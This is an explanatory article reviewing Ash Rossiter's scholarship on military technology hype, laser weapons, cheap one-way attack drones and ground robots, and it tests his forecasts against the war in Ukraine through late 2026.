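# Ash Rossiter on Drones, Robots and Autonomous Weapons after Ukraine

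## Ash Rossiter and how he judges claims about new weapons

Ash Rossiter is a scholar of defence and technology at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi. He studies how armed forces choose, adopt and use new weapons, especially drones, ground robots and other uncrewed weapons. These weapons have been in the news daily since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many commentators now describe drones as a revolution in warfare, but Rossiter is more hesitant to use that word.

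Rossiter thinks enthusiasts for a new weapon are often wrong about how soon it will matter, rather than about the weapon itself. In *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024), he and his co-author Peter Layton conclude that robots may well change how states fight, but that for now this remains mostly potential. They expect armed forces to take longer to absorb the machines than many analysts assume, and states to remain by far the most important users. Rossiter had already warned, in *High-Energy Laser Weapons* (2018), that an enemy who uses simple, established technology inventively can surprise a state as easily as an enemy with a technological breakthrough. Cheap drones have since made that warning more relevant.

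### Career and writings

Rossiter took a master's degree in war studies at King's College London in 2005 and a doctorate at the University of Exeter in 2014. Before entering academia, he worked in government and private business across the Middle East, according to *Ash Rossiter*, his fellow profile at the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He taught international security at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi from 2015, according to TRENDS's *Dr. Ash Rossiter*, and later moved to Rabdan. One of his books, *Security in the Gulf* (2020), is a history of local militaries before Britain's withdrawal from the region. He takes a historical approach to weapons too, and likes to compare current promises about them with earlier ones.

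Rossiter published his main writings on robots, drones and related weapons both before and after the invasion of Ukraine. Rabdan Academy's *Dr. Ashley Andrew Rossiter* lists the dates of most of them.

Before February 2022:

- *Drone Usage by Militant Groups* (2018)
- *High-Energy Laser Weapons* (winter 2018–19)
- *Bots on the Ground* (2020), on ground robots
- *The Impact of Military Robotics and Autonomous Systems across the Conflict Spectrum* (2020), which introduces a special issue of a journal
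- *Robotics, Autonomous Systems, and Contemporary International Security* (2021), as editor

From 2022 on, when he could begin to draw on Ukraine:

- *Turkey's Rise as a Drone Power* (2022), with Brendon J. Cannon
- *Military Technology and Revolutions in Warfare: Priming the Drone Debate* (2023)
- *AI-enabled Remote Warfare* (2023)
- *Hyping emerging military technology* (2023)
- *A One-way Attack Drone Revolution?* (2024), with Marcel Plichta
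- *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024), with Peter Layton
- *Cable Risk and Resilience in the Age of Uncrewed Undersea Vehicles* (2025)

Rossiter wrote the earlier texts before the war in Ukraine, so readers can judge him partly by checking any forecasts in them against the war.

### The machines, and who steers them

Rossiter and Layton define a robot as a physical machine that recognises, thinks and acts. It needs sensors, a computer, and "effectors", the parts that move it or let it act on its surroundings.

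A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target. Rossiter uses the term mainly for drones that are cheap and easy to produce. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. Such weapons offer affordable mass precision, meaning that they strike accurately and cost little enough to use in large numbers. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is smaller, and its pilot steers it through the drone's own camera, usually to strike at short range. A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives.

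An uncrewed ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked robot, usually remote-controlled, that carries supplies, casualties, mines or weapons. An uncrewed naval vessel is a boat or submarine without a crew, steered by a distant operator or its own software. Most of these machines depend on radio or satellite signals, so they are vulnerable to some degree to electronic warfare, which jams or fakes those signals.

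An uncrewed weapon is not necessarily autonomous, though people often treat the two terms as the same. Rossiter and Layton give the example of the American Predator, which has nobody aboard but is flown by human operators. Under remote control, a person picks the target and steers the drone all the way to it, so jamming the link can defeat the attack. With terminal guidance, a person usually still picks the target, but software steers the last stretch, and the drone can carry on after losing its link. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that flies itself to coordinates its crew entered before launch is not autonomous in this sense, because people chose what it would hit.

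Drones can gain range without losing human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes long-range drones in Ukraine that a pilot can see through and redirect in flight. It treats them as a new category of weapon, distinct from a cheap cruise missile, because they combine long range and low cost with direct human control.

### What he means by hype

Rossiter turned his scepticism into a theory in *Hyping emerging military technology*, which appeared in the journal *International Relations*. In the abstract he defines hype as "excessive expectations about the near-term impact of emerging technologies". Because the definition covers only the near term, a prediction that robots will dominate battlefields in forty years is not hype, even if it proves wrong, though the same prediction for three years from now might be. Rossiter writes that scholars had occasionally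 noticed such enthusiasm but had made little attempt to define it, explain it or study its effect on military innovation. He wants to know how it shapes the weapons that states pursue, and he points out that people acting on a state's behalf make those choices.

The abstract refers to an account of causes but does not include it. Rossiter explains his reasoning about causes in the laser article and in the opening chapter of his book with Layton.

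Rossiter and Layton argue that when competition is intense, governments fear that passing up even an outlandish project might hand victory to a rival. Because nobody can tell in advance which technology will prove decisive, pursuing many of them looks prudent. It is also hard to find out how ready a weapon is. Designers, the armed forces and policymakers all influence the assessment, with different motives and needs, and a weapon's boosters may play down both the engineering problems and the trouble an army will have in adopting it. In the laser article, Rossiter adds that large contractors stand to win public funds for risky research and have "likely" encouraged the hype, though he names no firm that did so.

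Rossiter and Layton include military commentators, technology enthusiasts and famous novelists among the people who spread hype. They also quote official sources, including a British military assessment that more capable robots will probably "change the face of warfare". They see technological determinism behind much of this, the belief that a technology will have its effect regardless of any obstacles.

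Hype can draw more attention and money to a weapon than its known merits justify, which leaves less money for other things. It can also lead an army to drop proven tools too early. But Rossiter and Layton think many technologies have benefited from hype, because a young technology may need inflated hopes to attract funds and coordinate the people who build it.

That concession makes the concept harder to use. If some hype attracts the funding for the breakthrough it oversells, spotting hype does not tell a defence ministry what to do about it. And no one can be sure that expectations were excessive until the promised date has passed. Rossiter partly acknowledges this when he writes that it is hard to calculate how much hype contributed to the present state of lasers.

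In a later article, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis of the United States and adds a psychological explanation. Lin argues that planners underestimate how long projects take and favour evidence that confirms their hopes, while programme managers competing for resources skew their forecasts. One of Lin's cases is the rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon that the American navy gave up in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million. In another later article, *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy examined four Russian weapons first used in Ukraine: two hypersonic missiles, an intermediate-range ballistic missile and a glide bomb. Expectations were wrong in all four cases, and in some they were too low. Rossiter's definition covers only the error of expecting too much, though he and Layton acknowledge the opposite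 error with the example of rocket propulsion, which experts dismissed and engineers took up decades later.

### The case of laser weapons

The laser article applies this method to a single technology. A laser's intense beam spreads very little, so it can keep heating a small spot on a distant target. Rossiter calls a laser "high-energy" if its continuous output is at least 20 kilowatts. These weapons are attractive because they fire quickly, cost almost nothing per shot, and can keep firing as long as they have power.

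People began promising laser weapons almost as soon as the laser was invented. In 1962 an American general wrote in a letter that it might be "the biggest breakthrough in the weapons area since the atomic bomb". Mao Zedong ordered a small group of Chinese scientists to work only on a death ray. In the 1980s a central part of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a plan for satellites that would use small nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers against incoming missiles, although many experts doubted that this could work. The Pentagon warned repeatedly of a "laser gap" with the Soviet Union, which never got beyond an early prototype. American spending on these lasers peaked in 1989 and fell quickly once slow Soviet progress became evident. Rossiter takes this pattern as evidence that fear of a rival drove the spending more than progress in the laboratory did. The pattern fits his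 explanation, but the Cold War was ending in the same years and military budgets were shrinking for other reasons too.

The Airborne Laser is his most expensive example. From the mid-1990s the US Air Force planned to fly a chemical laser at about 12,000 metres, above the densest air, and use it to burst the fuel tanks of ballistic missiles hundreds of kilometres away. In 1997 Sheila Widnall, the secretary of the air force, suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the microchip. The laser hit a missile in a test. But only a Boeing 747 could carry the equipment, and the beam was so weak that the aircraft would have had to circle very close to the enemy's launch sites. The United States spent $5 billion on the programme before cancelling it in 2012.

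A smaller American-Israeli laser destroyed rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds in field tests between 2000 and 2005, but its sponsors dropped it because it was hard to move, ran on hazardous chemicals and grew more expensive. Fibre lasers, which are compact and can be combined to produce a stronger beam, changed the outlook. Civilian demand sped up their development. By the time he wrote, Rossiter judged that short-range lasers had largely closed the gap between promise and readiness and would soon reach more armed forces, with cheap drones among their natural targets. He still listed many obstacles: bulk, cost, sensitivity to vibration, the need for skilled crews, and the way the atmosphere weakens the beam. He remained doubtful about using lasers on fighter jets or against ballistic missiles.

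By late 2026 lasers were shooting down drones in combat but still played a small part in air defence. Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* that Ukraine announced its first laser kill of a Russian drone, a jet-powered Shahed, on 25 November 2026. The laser's maker puts its range at up to one kilometre, and bad weather and high set-up costs still limit such weapons. Israel had already shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones with lasers in autumn 2024. Yet it made little use of its Iron Beam laser in the early 2026 war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, because the air force says it needs 14 batteries to make a real difference. Some forecasts in the article put laser defence against ballistic missiles five to ten years off, or longer.

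Rossiter's split verdict has therefore held up well, although what he expected "soon" took about six years. Lin also allows that directed-energy weapons, including lasers, may fill an important niche in the American arsenal. But Lin was out of date when he wrote in 2026 that no country had documented a battlefield kill with a laser, since Israel's defence ministry had disclosed its own in June 2025.

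Rossiter therefore concluded that the Pentagon should spread research money over many technologies, and over civilian firms as well as arms makers, and see what develops.

### When a weapon counts as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to make earlier ways of fighting obsolete, so new equipment alone does not qualify. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* describes it as technology combined with new operational concepts and organisations that adapt. Some historians reserve the term "military revolution" for upheavals that remake states and societies as well as armies, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons.

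Technology may not be the main cause of a military revolution. Rossiter and Layton cite Napoleon's army, the best of its age, which succeeded because of its organisation, morale and command. It had little new equipment apart from standardised artillery. In the notes to his 2020 introduction on military robotics, Rossiter also accepts that organisational change can drive such a revolution.

He and Layton acknowledge that scholars have no agreed threshold for how big a change must be to count as a revolution, and that any line is arbitrary. Two people can therefore agree on everything that drones have done and still disagree about whether it was a revolution. Rossiter prefers a strict standard. The book argues that few technologies are truly revolutionary unless the term is defined so broadly that it becomes useless, and for drones it refers the reader to his "Priming the Drone Debate".

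Rossiter's *Military technology and revolutions in warfare* is a three-page introduction to a set of essays in *Defense & Security Analysis*. In the abstract, he asks how far a new technology can alter ways of fighting or decide battles. He does not give a verdict on drones, and leaves readers to weigh the contributors' arguments. The same issue includes Kreps and Lushenko's (2023) essay *Drones in modern war*, whose subtitle lists "evolutionary, revolutionary, or both" as the possible answers.

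Until then, much of the argument had been about stealth. *The Enduring Hider-Finder Competition in Air Warfare* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes and questions the view that drones were revolutionary partly because their small size let them slip past radar and into defended airspace. Cheap one-way attack drones raise a different problem, because a defender may see them coming and still run short of missiles to shoot them down.

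## Cheap attack drones and what they can achieve

Rossiter took up this problem with Marcel Plichta, a former analyst at the US Department of Defense who had moved to the University of St Andrews. In the abstract of *A One-way Attack Drone Revolution?*, Plichta and Rossiter (2024) argue that cheap, easy-to-produce one-way attack drones have "underappreciated war-shaping potential", which is a weaker claim than that the drones are revolutionary. The abstract only outlines the argument, but an essay that Plichta wrote alone in 2023 supplies much of the detail.

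### The argument of the 2024 article

They begin by complaining that scholars in their own field, strategy, usually study the most sophisticated drones that states own, which are expensive, hard to acquire and therefore few. In his essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Beyond Reapers and DJI Mavics*, Plichta complained that scholars of irregular warfare looked at only two kinds of drone, neither of which includes the Shahed: big armed drones such as the American Reaper, and the small quadcopters that insurgents adapt. When the United States announced in mid-2022 that Russia would acquire Iranian drones, few observers looked beyond Iran's large reusable models, but Russia then attacked Kyiv with Shaheds.

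The abstract mentions the "complementary characteristics" of attack drones without listing them. In his essay, Plichta lists low cost, long range, better precision than a rocket or mortar, and a design simple enough for rebels as well as the Russian army. He put the price of a Shahed-136 at about $30,000 and its estimated range at up to 2,000 kilometres. The combination matters because a cheap weapon that usually misses does little harm at long range, while an accurate one that costs millions is too expensive to fire by the hundred.

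Armies long had to choose between precision and mass. Since the Cold War, advanced armed forces have relied on small numbers of accurate weapons such as cruise missiles, according to Asia Times. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) attributes the rise of affordable mass precision, which other writers call "precise mass", to the falling price of electronics. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, now costs 0.13% of what it cost in 1980.

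Plichta and Rossiter say they drew their evidence from "recent and ongoing conflicts", but they do not name them in the abstract. Plichta's essay covers Yemen, Syria and Ukraine. In Syria, a single drone killed an American contractor and injured six other people at a coalition base in March 2023. In Ukraine, Russia launched Shaheds in large numbers to get past air defences or to support missile strikes. Plichta thought this worked because modern air defences are designed for a few very capable attackers rather than many mediocre ones.

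The two authors are more careful about strategic effects than about these tactical gains. They expect strategic effects only "under certain circumstances", when someone uses the drones against an enemy's homeland. Yemen is the clearest case in Plichta's essay. Over several years the Houthis, Iran-backed rebels, launched hundreds of drones at oil and military sites to make Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stop backing the Yemeni government. The Saudis said they shot most of them down, but they still pleaded for more air defences, and Plichta counts the campaign among the reasons they looked for a way out of the war.

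*The drone revolution?*, an article about the wider debate, also treats the Houthis as an early case of successful coercion. It argues that a state intervening in someone else's war usually has limited aims and can withdraw, while the local side is fighting for its survival. Drones can then be enough to make the intervention more trouble than it is worth. By that reasoning, coercion with drones would be much harder in Ukraine, because neither government regards the war as optional.

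### Turkey's reusable drones

Rossiter had earlier studied the kind of drone that he and Plichta think gets too much attention. He and Brendon Cannon wrote *Turkey's rise as a drone power* (2022) about armed drones that release their weapons and fly home. In the abstract, they accept that the Turkish state worked hard to acquire these drones, but they emphasize trial and error, with Turkey's leaders learning from their first operations and changing both their tactics and their foreign policy as they went.

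Rossiter (2021), in *Turkey's Path to Drone Power*, describes Turkey's use of drones in Libya in more detail. The best-known Turkish model, the Bayraktar TB2, can fly for 24 hours and carries laser-guided munitions. Turkey had only about 130 drones of all designs. In June 2019 it sent ten TB2s to Libya to help the government in Tripoli. According to some reports, the government's opponents had destroyed all ten by the end of October, and the manufacturer could not build replacements fast enough. Modified TB2s did much better the following spring and helped the government retake nearly all of western Libya.

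After Turkish drones reportedly knocked out eight Russian-made air-defence systems in Syria within a week in 2020, Turkish officials spoke of a deadly drone "swarm". Rossiter called the emphasis on drones something of an exaggeration, because Turkish rockets and artillery had worked alongside them. He also warned that other states were studying these campaigns and might be better prepared for the next one. Russia adapted after a slow start. According to Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Turkish TB2 drones helped Ukraine repel the first attack in 2022, but Russia shot most of them down once it loosened the rules for firing its missiles.

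Losing ten TB2s left Tripoli in trouble, but Russia can lose ten Shaheds with little effect. Its raids in November 2026 ranged from 96 to 707 one-way attack drones, according to the newsletter Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*.

### FPV drones and loitering munitions

The abstract of the 2024 article mentions neither FPV drones nor loitering munitions. Plichta's 2023 definition would include both, since it covers any drone that crashes into its target or explodes above it. But he singled out cheap fixed-wing drones that fly hundreds of miles, and the claim about an enemy's homeland fits those best. An FPV drone normally reaches only targets near the front, though Ukraine has used quadcopters to attack airfields far behind it at least once, in June 2025, as The Week's *Death from above* recounts.

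Loitering munitions are older than armed quadcopters and often more expensive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates their first commercial success to the late 1980s, when Israel's Harpy, which hunts enemy radars, went on sale. The related Harop costs almost as much as many cruise missiles, according to European Security & Defence, which contrasts it with a $200 quadcopter carrying a warhead. Arguments about cheap drones therefore do not apply to the Harop.

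Loitering munitions and FPV drones do different jobs at the front. Pettyjohn describes surveillance drones finding an enemy gun, which a loitering munition such as Russia's Lancet then destroys. FPV drones, which cost about $400 each when she wrote, chase vehicles and soldiers. They are far more numerous than loitering munitions. In October 2026 Ukraine's forces stopped 809 Lancets and more than 43,000 small tactical drones of various kinds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

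### What each arriving drone costs

A simple calculation, which is not Rossiter's, illustrates why it can be worth launching a weapon that the enemy usually shoots down. Suppose each drone costs *c* and the defence stops a share *p*. An attacker who launches *N* drones spends *Nc*, and *N*(1 − *p*) of them arrive, so each arrival costs *c*/(1 − *p*). The Royal Australian Air Force gives a price of $35,000 for LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed drone. If the defence stops 90% of them, the attacker must launch ten for one to arrive, at a total cost of $350,000.

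If the defender shoots down a share *p* of the drones and each kill takes one interceptor at price *i*, the defender spends *ip*/(1 − *p*) for each drone that gets through. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost about $1,000 (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*), while an American Patriot missile costs about $4 million (Delo.ua, *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*).

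| Share stopped | Drones launched per arrival | Attacker's cost per arrival | Defender's cost with interceptor drones | Defender's cost with Patriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $70,000 | $1,000 | $4 million |
| 80% | 5 | $175,000 | $4,000 | $16 million |
| 90% | 10 | $350,000 | $9,000 | $36 million |
| 95% | 20 | $700,000 | $19,000 | $76 million |

At a 90% interception rate, a defender who relies on Patriots spends about a hundred times as much as the attacker, but if the defender uses interceptor drones, the attacker spends nearly forty times as much as the defender. Small improvements in a good defence also raise the attacker's costs sharply, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the cost of each drone that gets through.

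The table understates the defender's costs because it leaves out radars, crews and interceptors that miss. It also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit, and spending $4 million to save a power station may be sensible.

Defenders can run out of missiles before they run out of money. In the 2026 war with Iran, they used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days, which President Volodymyr Zelensky said was more than Ukraine had received in four years. The United States had already spent more than $1 billion protecting ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, whose Shahed-type drones cost about $35,000 each, according to Small Wars Journal (2025).

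Russia has since made cheap defence harder by fitting Shaheds with jet engines. Stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon used (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*).

### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Plichta (2025) tested part of the argument in *Precise mass in action* by analysing Ukraine's use of one-way attack drones against Russian military and industrial sites between June 2022 and January 2025. He found that the drones imposed "severe costs" on Russia even though air defences could shoot them down. According to a photo caption published with the study, such drones can have a "strategic impact on the defender".

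That supports the 2024 article, but it comes from one of the article's two authors, and the abstract gives no figure for the costs. The abstract also does not define "strategic". Ukraine's campaign counts as strategic if heavy damage to an enemy's industry is enough, but not if the enemy must change its policy, as the Saudis arguably did. Russia was still fighting and bombing Ukrainian cities almost two years after the last month the study covers.

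Ukraine has greatly expanded the campaign since then. Most of its targets in November 2026 were industrial and economic, including oil refineries and chemical plants, Owl Insight reports. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones so far in 2026, according to a tally of its daily reports in Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The claimed average rose from 118 a day early in the year to 537 in November.

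Those claims are hard to reconcile with Ukrainian production. Russia said it shot down 18,200 drones in August. That month Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 9,300 a month, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The Russian ministry may also be counting smaller drones, or it may be exaggerating. It publishes only the number of drones it says it destroyed, so outsiders cannot work out what share got through.

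### The race over Ukraine in 2026

Ukraine publishes figures for Russian launches as well as interceptions, which makes the contest over its own cities easier to follow. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces that contest. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in mid-May, but Ukraine had by then built many interceptor drones and shot down many of the Russian ones. Russian launches fell noticeably, and Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds. It launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and a growing share of its drones got through.

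Ukraine has been catching up again. It intercepted about 55% of the jets in September, according to Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026). The rate reached 66% in October, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and 77% in the last full week of November, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). By the formula above, each jet that arrived cost Russia about 2.2 times the price of one drone in September and more than four times by late November.

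Jet drones may still be worth their price. In October Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds, so about one in nine got through, compared with one in three jet drones. Jet drones therefore cost Russia less for each one that gets through if their price is less than about three times that of the propeller version. Russia seems to think they are worth buying. Zelensky said Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

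These swings fit the article's cautious wording. Within half a year, Russia's drones had more effect in July than in early June, and Ukraine has since reduced that effect. A study's conclusion about how useful the drones were would have depended on the month it ended.

### Evolution or revolution

A few months before the 2024 article appeared, Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued that the change drones brought was evolutionary, not revolutionary. She uses a demanding test from the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, under which a revolution must raise military effectiveness dramatically, often tenfold or more.

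In her view, small drones fell short of that because they worked best alongside artillery. They made ordinary shells precise by finding targets and correcting the gunners' aim, but they could not replace the guns. A standard American 155-millimetre shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carried about three. Guns could fire rapid salvos, but each FPV drone needed its own skilled pilot, and jamming could cut the pilot's link to it. One FPV drone usually disabled a tank without destroying it. She also noted that each side quickly copied the other's inventions, so neither kept an advantage for long.

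Little of this contradicts Plichta and Rossiter. Pettyjohn wrote mostly about the front line, while their boldest claim is about strikes on the enemy's homeland. She also shares their central premise that drones need not survive if they are cheap and plentiful enough to replace. The main difference is that Pettyjohn sees the change at the tactical level, whereas Plichta and Rossiter think drones can sometimes have strategic effects. Neither side says that drones alone will decide the war, and Pettyjohn explicitly says they will not.

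Her account of the front is now more out of date than their account of long-range strikes. She called artillery the war's dominant weapon. By 2025, drones were causing up to 80% of casualties on both sides, according to The Week. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) gives the same upper figure for Russian casualties. These are estimates, but even a much lower share would be a large change from early 2024.

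The scale of production explains much of what cheap attack drones can achieve. In July 2026, Zelensky said Ukraine was making ten million drones a year and aiming for twenty million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Matlack and Gill had expected seven million for 2026. By October, state deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the previous year's level (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Most of these are FPV drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts their number at eight to nine million this year and credits them with moving Russia away from assaults by groups of 30 to 50 soldiers.

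Davis argues that this has changed the character of war, because armies still need to gather troops to take ground, but troops gathered within reach of cheap drones get killed. He calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile buys more than 130 FPV drones, so even if nine in ten fail, the drones have 13 times the effect. This assumes that every Javelin hits and that an FPV hit does as much damage as a Javelin hit, which Pettyjohn's point about disabled tanks gives reason to doubt. Ukrainian experts also support her point about skill. They told Matlack and Gill that the pilot accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success.

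The heavy casualties have not restored movement to the front. Meduza's *how drones change everything and nothing* (2025) concluded that rapid advances were still impossible and deep breakthroughs had become far harder. It warned that drones, and both armies' hopes for them, could prolong the stalemate for years.

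## Robots on the ground and at sea

Aerial drones have made the Ukrainian front so dangerous that both armies now send robots on trips that soldiers and trucks used to make. In *Bots on the ground* (June 2020), published more than a year and a half before Russia's full-scale invasion, Rossiter considered whether ground robots would transform land warfare.

In the paper's abstract, Rossiter predicts that ground robots will "almost certainly" become a major, perhaps indispensable, part of land operations. But he expects them to keep raising unrealistic hopes of an imminent revolution, as other promising weapons have. In his view, they had not yet fulfilled their promise when he wrote.

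### The forecast of 2020

Ground robots already had a long history. The Soviet Union sent two battalions of remote-controlled "teletanks" against Finland in 1940, and Britain used a bomb-disposal robot called the Wheelbarrow in Northern Ireland from the early 1970s. In the late 1980s, two American companies built prototypes that an operator controlled with a joystick through a fibre-optic cable. By 2008, American forces had nearly 2,000 small tracked robots called Talons in the field.

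Expectations for ground robots far exceeded what they could do. Rossiter cites an American general who suggested in 2014 that robots might replace a quarter of US combat soldiers by 2030. When he wrote, the latest excitement was about the Uran-9, an armed robot that Russia said it had sent to Syria. Rossiter found no hard evidence that Russia had tried any robots in combat beyond fairly basic mine-clearing ones. He cites a Russian military researcher who reported that, among low buildings, operators could control the Uran-9 from only 300 to 500 metres away, instead of several kilometres.

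The abstract doesn't say what would count as a revolution in military affairs, but Rossiter and Layton suggest two conditions in their later book. They write that predictions of revolution rest on the belief that countries will replace large numbers of troops with robots. They also think much depends on whether robots add to what armies already do or force them to invent new ways of fighting.

The second condition is partly organisational. Armies exist to carry out established tasks in a uniform way, which makes them slow to change. Rossiter and Layton argue that armies accept a new machine more easily if it improves on something they already do. Their example is Giulio Douhet, an Italian advocate of air power, who in 1921 asked only for aircraft to support the army and navy. He later admitted he had held back his more radical ideas to avoid offending his superiors. By this reasoning, an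 army is likely to adopt a robot that carries ammunition sooner than one that attacks a trench without infantry.

### Why ground robots are harder to use than drones

Rossiter gives two reasons why aerial drones developed faster. Aircraft already had communication networks that drones could use, and there is less in the sky to block a radio signal. On the ground, a building or a ditch can cut the link between a robot and its operator.

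In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, retired US Marine Jorge Rivero recalls spending nearly forty minutes driving a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb in Afghanistan in 2013. The robot had four cameras, but none showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit, so he had to stop every few metres and compare the pictures. Signal loss was his team's most common reason for failure, and when it happened the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

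Ukrainian crews have more ways to stay connected to their robots. They use Starlink satellite terminals, ordinary radio, fibre-optic cables and aerial drones that relay the signal. But Russian jamming still breaks radio links, Ukrainian jammers sometimes interfere with their own side's robots, and a slow satellite connection can make the video too poor to drive by.

Ground robots are also slow. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that a single robot in one Ukrainian unit made 18 supply trips in a month and drove for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours a trip. Enemy drones have plenty of time to find a robot that spends hours in the open, and Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses.

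Mud, rough ground and mines damage tracks and motors. Rossiter had already noted that the robots America sent to Iraq broke down far too often. American teams there and in Afghanistan shipped broken robots back to the manufacturers in Massachusetts, and Rivero thinks doing this would be hopeless in a larger war. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of ten to twelve people near the front that repair robots in hours and change their radio frequencies when Russia finds a new way to jam them.

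Rossiter said that each ground robot needs at least one operator, and that large robots with weapons or complicated sensors need at least two or three. A ground robot also needs drone pilots to watch the route and mechanics to repair damage. It therefore moves people away from the most dangerous places, but does not free all of them for other work.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ground robots mostly carry supplies. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes with them in one month, and estimates put their share of its front-line deliveries at 70% to 80%. In the embattled cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, the share was 90%, according to Rivero.

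Ground robots also bring back the wounded. In one evacuation in 2026, a robot travelled 36.5 kilometres in a little over two hours, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War*. The robot came under fire and hit two anti-personnel mines, but the wounded soldier suffered no further injuries.

Other robots lay or clear mines. One Ukrainian mine-clearing model costs about $20,000 and covers 7,000 square metres a day. Some robots carry explosives into Russian positions and detonate there. They can carry a far larger charge than a quadcopter, so they can destroy a fortified position that a small drone would only damage. Robots armed with machine guns or grenade launchers support infantry or guard a position.

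Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground robots to the front in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, as Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

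One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain stop ground robots from arriving on four missions out of five. A robot in the 3rd Assault Brigade can carry about 200 kilograms, so at that rate it would take about 25 trips to deliver one tonne. Ukraine can accept this failure rate because the robots are cheap and the alternative is to send soldiers along the same route.

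The Ukrainian General Staff says robots have cut casualties by up to 30%. That figure is an upper limit, and it comes from an army that is promoting the machines. It is also hard to know how many soldiers would have been killed or wounded without them.

Russia also uses ground robots, and the counts of its losses differ. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them that year, which forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead. But the General Staff's own tally for the whole war was only 3,213 on 23 November. Part of the gap may come from robots that Ukraine hit but did not destroy.

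The first part of Rossiter's forecast has therefore come true in Ukraine, where some units could hardly supply their front line without robots. He gave no date in the abstract, so we cannot judge his timing from the war. Several of the obstacles he described remain. The biggest change was the increased danger from aerial drones, which made even unreliable robots worth sending.

### Attacks without infantry

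The second part of the forecast is harder to judge, because a few robot attacks have come close to what enthusiasts promised. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions in the Kharkiv region with ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. Soldiers still planned the attack and controlled the machines remotely.

In summer 2025, a robot with a heavy machine gun defended a Ukrainian position for 45 days, and no Ukrainian soldiers died there. It belonged to NC13, a company Ukraine had set up that year to fight with ground robots. The robot replaced the soldiers at the position but still depended on many others elsewhere. Drone pilots from other units watched the area and reported Russian movements, and an operator then drove the robot to a suitable spot and directed its fire.

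On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots and aerial drones had, for the first time in the war, captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. Forecast International writes that they did so "on their own", but Ukraine's ground robots normally have human operators. Forecast International does not say where the position was, how large it was, or who held it afterwards. Who held it matters because capturing a position is of little use if soldiers must then cross the same dangerous ground to occupy it.

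A larger attack failed that autumn. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers towards Russian lines, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Some of the robots carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were meant to explode. The account comes from Russian sources (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*), so it may exaggerate the Russian success. Axe thinks the failure will not matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of robots and the next attack might get through.

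In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot near Lyman, probably the first time soldiers had done so in any war.

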